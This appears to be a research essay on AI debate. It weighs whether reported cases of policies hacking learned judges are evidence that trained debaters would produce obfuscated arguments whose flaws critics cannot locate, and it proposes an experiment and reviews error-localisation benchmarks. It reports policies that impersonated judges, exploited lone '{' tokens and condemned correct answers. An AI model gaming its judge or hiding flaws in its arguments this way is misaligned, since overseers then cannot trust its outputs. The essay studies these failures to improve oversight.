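The cases support the claim that, given enough optimization, policies tend to exploit the judge errors they can reach. This is slightly weaker than the claim that optimization finds a judge's errors, which is where the inference from hacked judges begins. Gao and colleagues' policies kept gaining higher proxy scores while true quality fell. Kenton and colleagues' baseline learned to impersonate the judge in almost every output. In the MATH debates, adding an opponent did not remove the pattern, since the critic learned to condemn right answers as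 well as wrong ones.

However, training missed many of the judges' errors. Bukharin and colleagues' ordinary training found few of the severe errors that a dedicated search found in the same reward model. In one check in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, the researchers built a judge that accepted any answer without the usual box around it, and the policy was exploiting this from step 150, after about 300 rewards. But when they trained an unseeded policy against a judge that often accepted a lone "{", the policy produced "{" or one of the other 13 patterns only 5 times in 76,800 responses and never learned to exploit them.

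Few people dispute that debate judges will be learned models. It is less certain that obfuscated arguments will win before such judges, because that depends on the debate's rules and on how inclined the judge is to reject arguments. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol, a critic can beat an obfuscated argument by giving calibrated probabilities, without finding the flaw. A judge as inclined to reject arguments as the one in the long MATH debates would probably reject many obfuscated ones. However, both this protocol and such a judge can also make honest arguments lose.

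### What a better judge can fix

The inference then concludes that training will find obfuscated arguments. This treats them as one more kind of judge error, but an obfuscated argument can win even if the judge makes no mistake about any step it examines. (Researchers who monitor models' written reasoning also use "obfuscation" for a policy hiding its intentions there, which is a different problem.)

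Suppose a false argument has one flawed step. To expose it, the critic has to direct the judge to that step, and the judge has to recognize the flaw. If L is the chance that the critic points to the right step and e is the chance that the judge then misjudges it, the chance of exposing the argument is

L(1 − e).

A judge exploit works by making e large. For example, a judge might tend to overlook a wrong sum because the solution sounds confident. The critic can easily find the error, so L might be 0.95, but if e is 0.6, the critic exposes it only 38% of the time. Retraining the judge until e falls to 0.05 would raise this to 90%.

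An obfuscated argument works by making L small. In the introduction's example of 20 random checks on 1,000 steps, L is 0.02. The same improvement in the judge raises the chance of exposure from 0.8% to 1.9%, and even with a perfect judge the chance would be only 2%.

The judge's confidence may even be reasonable. If the judge checks 20 random steps, all of them will be sound in a correct argument, and there is a 98% chance that all of them will be sound in the obfuscated one. A judge who began with even odds, read all 20 steps properly and found them sound should now be only about 50.5% confident that the argument is correct.

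A critic can be in this position even when it knows the conclusion is false. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts often have good reason to be 90% sure of an answer without being able to write an argument a layperson could check. They may be confident because they have seen many similar problems. A model may likewise recognize a wrong answer quickly using concepts it learned in training. If the argument for that answer avoids those concepts, they may not help the model find the false step.

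Like any other bad habit, a judge's tendency to trust a long argument because nobody has refuted it can be exploited in training. This is reward hacking in the broad sense, since the policy gains reward that it should not get. But a judge can't fix this habit by itself. The extra reward for being right is 1 − m − f, where m is the share of right answers the judge rejects and f is the share of wrong answers it accepts. If the judge cannot tell obfuscated arguments from honest ones, it accepts both at the same rate, so the extra reward is zero however trusting or suspicious the judge becomes. With an ordinary exploit, a better judge can reduce f without increasing m.

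Success against exploits is therefore little evidence of success against obfuscation. Retraining a judge on its mistakes or adding more judges mainly reduces e. A training run could eliminate impersonation, invented rules and padding while some winning arguments still contained errors that no critic could locate.

Kenton and colleagues provide stronger evidence than this because they compared the judge's verdicts with correct answers. The judge's accuracy would have fallen if obfuscated arguments had begun to win often, but it stayed stable in the main debates, so the debaters probably did not rely on obfuscation. However, the solutions were short enough for a critic to check every line, which gave the debaters little opportunity to obfuscate.

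### Why training might find obfuscation anyway

A defender of the inference can accept this distinction and still expect obfuscated arguments. The training algorithm reinforces whatever wins, whether or not the judge has misread anything. An argument that no critic can refute would also earn reward for longer than an exploit, because developers can't remove it by retraining the judge.

Developers will probably remove the easiest exploits first, leaving other ways to win. In Barnes and Christiano's physics debates, obfuscation became the main obstacle after new rules stopped evasion and ambiguity. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* blocked one pattern in each of four runs, and its exposure measure correctly predicted which pattern would win next in three of them. The winning strategy does not have to be simple or familiar, since nobody had designed the one that Liu and colleagues' policy found.

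This is a good reason to take the risk seriously, but removing exploits also makes honest answers more rewarding by comparison. Kenton and colleagues instructed a proposer to plant errors, but during training it went back to solving the problems, probably because that was the easier way to win. The argument for expecting obfuscation is therefore strongest when honest answers can't compete, either because the question is too hard for the proposer or because the rules assign the proposer a false answer.

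Obfuscated arguments also have to be learnable through training. Either they already make up enough of the policy's responses, about 0.8% by the exposure estimate, or the policy has to build them up from short versions that a competent critic can defeat.

The best reply is that capable models may already write such arguments. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) audits eight proofs from one model. It describes proofs that read fluently but rest on a few unjustified assumptions, and it traces every failure to such an assumption. Mathematicians make similar mistakes without any training against a judge. Barnes and Christiano note that people have believed some incorrect proofs for years.

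These proofs resemble obfuscated arguments because a few bad steps ruin them, but the auditor found the faults. Another difference is that a mathematician may believe an incorrect proof, whereas the critic of an obfuscated argument knows that the conclusion is false.

Still, the starting rate could be high enough even if most false proofs are easy to refute. Suppose 20% of a proposer's arguments are fluent and false, and a critic who knows they are false cannot find the flaw in 5% of them. Obfuscated arguments then make up 1% of the total, slightly more than the estimate requires. If the critic fails on only 0.5% of the fluent false arguments, the rate is 0.1%, well below the estimate. The 20% and the 5% are invented, and nobody has measured the real rates for debaters on hard questions.

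### Why hacked judges are weak evidence

Policies hack judges in many settings where obfuscation plays no part, so we should expect to see hacking whether or not debaters would find obfuscated arguments. Observed hacking is therefore little evidence that they would.

For illustration, suppose you think there is a 30% chance that training would lead debaters to obfuscation. If it would, you expect policies to hack learned judges with a probability of 98%. If it would not, you still expect this with a probability of 90%. After observing hacking, your belief should be

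(0.30 × 0.98) / (0.30 × 0.98 + 0.70 × 0.90) = 0.318,

or about 32%. An absence of hacking would have told you much more. It has a probability of 2% if debaters would find obfuscation and 10% if they would not, so your belief should have dropped from 30% to about 8%.

Eight independent observations with these probabilities would raise the belief to 46%. The eight cases should raise it less, because they share a cause. Once we know that learned judges make systematic errors and that training reinforces them, we largely expect to see another hacked grader, so finding one adds little evidence.

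The result depends on how likely hacking is with and without obfuscation. Someone who thought hacking was only 50% likely without obfuscation would raise their probability of obfuscation from 30% to 46% after seeing one case of hacking. But 50% is hard to defend when policies have learned to exploit judges with a lone "{", false praise and long critiques.

### Asking which step fails

A more informative experiment would give the false argument to a critic as capable as the proposer and ask which step fails. With trained debaters, it could proceed as follows:

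1. Collect false arguments that won their debates.
2. Ask the critic separately whether each conclusion is true, and keep the arguments whose conclusions it knows to be false.
3. Give each argument to a fresh copy of the critic, with as much time to reason as the proposer had, and ask for the flawed step.
4. Compare the critic's answer with a trusted record of where the flaw is.
5. Repeat the test with false arguments written before training and with sound arguments of the same length.

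If the critic names the flawed step but the judge still accepts the argument, the problem is the judge. If the critic believes the false conclusion, the debaters may share a blind spot, as both sides did when KataGo played against itself. If the critic knows the conclusion is false but finds the flawed step little more often than it would by guessing, the argument meets the central condition for obfuscation. To tell whether training made such arguments more common, we need to compare them with arguments from before training.

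The sound arguments are a check on the critic. A critic told to find a flaw may name one whether or not it exists, and would then sometimes be right by luck. If C is the share of flawed steps that the critic locates and g is the share that guessing would locate, a fairer score is

(C − g) / (1 − g).

The corrected score is zero for a critic that guesses and one for a critic that is always right. The correction matters most for short arguments, where guessing works fairly often.

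The trusted record is the hardest part to supply, because an experimenter may be no better than the critic at finding the flaw. One solution is to use arguments that a computer can check line by line, and another is to withhold information from the debaters. For example, an experimenter who multiplies two large primes knows which claims about the product's factors are false, but neither debater can work this out.

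This test could change someone's mind much more than another hacked judge would. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the critic misses many flaws if training leads to obfuscation, and a 5% chance if it doesn't. Seeing the critic miss many flaws would then raise someone's confidence that training leads to obfuscation from 30% to 84%. The chance that the critic locates nearly every flaw might be 40% if training leads to obfuscation and 95% if it doesn't, so seeing that result would lower their confidence from 30% to 15%.

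### Detecting an error and locating it

Several groups have measured whether models can locate errors, though not in arguments by trained debaters. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to answer questions, detect whether an answer had flaws, and write critiques of it. Each model learned all three tasks together, so it could use the same knowledge for each. They then had the model write two answers to the same question and compared two ways of choosing the better one, using either the model's flaw detector or the seriousness of its critiques. People or a program checked the critiques.

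Detection worked better than critiques for summaries and for logic puzzles in which the critic had to name a violated condition, but worse for reading comprehension and for six-digit addition, where the critic had to name a wrong digit. For summaries, the gap stayed about the same as models became more capable. Saunders and colleagues concluded that larger models may still be able to detect flaws that they don't state in their critiques.

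But a detector can succeed without knowing what the flaw is. Saunders and colleagues suggest that their detector might recognize the writing style of people whose answers were often poor. Critiques also have an advantage, because a model can try out an objection it is unsure of, and checking the objection reveals whether it is valid.

Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, more directly separated detecting an error from locating it. They collected 237 step-by-step solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions. Of the solutions, 107 contained an error, including 24 that still reached the right answer. Eight models, from fairly weak to very capable, acted as critics, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had written a third of the solutions. The critics had to say whether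 each solution contained an error and, if so, name the first false step.

The critics worked once without the correct answer and once with it. The table shows their average results, in per cent. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of flawed solutions that they flagged and the share of sound solutions that they passed:

| Result | Without the correct answer | With the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
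| Balanced accuracy | 63.7 | 79.6 |
| Flawed solutions: no step named | 38.3 | 16.5 |
| Flawed solutions: correct step named | 26.1 | 37.9 |
| Flawed solutions: later step named | 20.9 | 34.7 |
| Flawed solutions: earlier step named | 14.7 | 11.0 |

Knowing the answer helped the critics notice that something was wrong, but helped them much less in finding the error. When they named a step in a flawed solution, they were right about 42% of the time without the answer and 45% with it. A program that only compared the final answers would have had a balanced accuracy of 88.8%.

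This resembles the position of a critic who knows that an obfuscated argument's conclusion is false but still has to find out why. The resemblance is limited because these were ordinary mistakes, in solutions that typically had 10 to 13 steps, and nobody had trained the models to hide them. Some of the critics were also much weaker than the models that wrote the solutions. Without the correct answer, balanced accuracy ranged from 52.5%, close to chance, to 84.4%.

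The reference labels were also uncertain. When physicists and a separate panel of models both named a first false step, they chose the same one only 51% of the time. On the 19 solutions where both groups and the final label agreed, the critics located 38% of the errors without the answer and 63% with it.

### Errors that critics overlook or invent

Yeadon and colleagues also told seven of the critics that the correct answer to each problem was the wrong one the solution had reached. In 177 cases, a critic had earlier located the exact error without being given any answer. The critic passed the solution in 98 of these cases when given the false answer, but in only 2 when given the true one.

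Then they reversed the deception by telling critics that a sound solution had reached the wrong answer. The share of sound solutions that critics flagged rose by 58 percentage points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the critic faulted a step in the reasoning, not just the conclusion. A judge can't treat a named step as proof that the critic has found a flaw, because the critic may have started from the premise that the conclusion is false and picked the step that looks weakest.

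*Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) found the opposite problem in medical notes. It tested models on pairs of notes, one with an error and one without. On four datasets, the evidence models cited overlapped with the erroneous sentence in 42% to 87% of cases on average. But the models often failed to tell the two notes apart, mainly because they reported errors too readily. Pointing at the right sentence is therefore not enough either, which is another reason to include sound arguments in the test.

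Other experiments suggest why errors are hard to locate. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) examined records of AI agents using software tools. The strongest model tested judged 81.6% of individual steps correctly but found the first error only 65.8% of the time, perhaps because one early mistake makes many later steps look wrong. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) similarly distinguishes the step where a mistake becomes visible from the step where it began.

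Some flaws in reasoning lie in how the steps fit together. *PRISM-Bench* (2025) altered the written reasoning for visual puzzles and asked models to find the first error. The models found 57.8% of the errors in which a step extended a pattern incorrectly, but only 38.9% of those created by removing a necessary step and 28.7% of those created by changing the order. In an obfuscated argument, the false assertion may be that one claim implies another, and a critic who checks each claim by itself could miss it.

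A critic in a debate doesn't always need to find the first error. *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (2026) describes a model that solved a problem correctly, then reviewed a flawed solution and pointed out a real counting error. The benchmark marked the review as incorrect because the solution had gone wrong earlier. That objection might have been enough to win a debate, so scores for finding the first error can understate how well a critic would do.

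### Models examining their own mistakes

The closest match to a critic of equal ability comes from Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*. They told eight models, with between 3 and 120 billion parameters, that their own solutions to mathematics, science and common-sense questions were wrong, and asked them to find the first bad step. Each model then discarded everything from the step it chose onwards and tried again.

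Between 36% and 90% of the models' choices, depending on the model, fell at or before the first error when they had written their solutions one step at a time, compared with 17% to 67% when they had to quote the error from continuous text. Larger models generally did better with separate steps. Numbered steps did not protect Kenton and colleagues' judge, but steps seem to help a critic who already knows there is an error.

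Choosing a step before the error counted as a success, so a model that always chose the first step would have had a perfect score. The larger models' choices clustered around the actual error, which suggests they were not doing this. The researchers had no certain record of the errors and relied on three Claude models to identify them. All three agreed in 68% of cases. The retries provide some independent support for these labels, since the tested models were 2.7 times as likely to reach the right answer when they had removed what was labeled as the first error.

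Models often fail to locate ordinary errors in short solutions whose writers were not trained to defeat a critic. A low score on arguments from trained debaters would therefore not by itself show that training had produced obfuscation. The score would have to be lower than for similar arguments from before training, and stay low when the critic had more time and a fresh start.

Elasky and colleagues recommend a related check before using debate to assign rewards. A developer would label a small sample of the intended tasks, measure how much better the critic is than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and use debate only where the critic is better. A critic could pass this check and still be unable to say which step of an obfuscated argument is wrong, so the sample would also need labels for the flawed steps.
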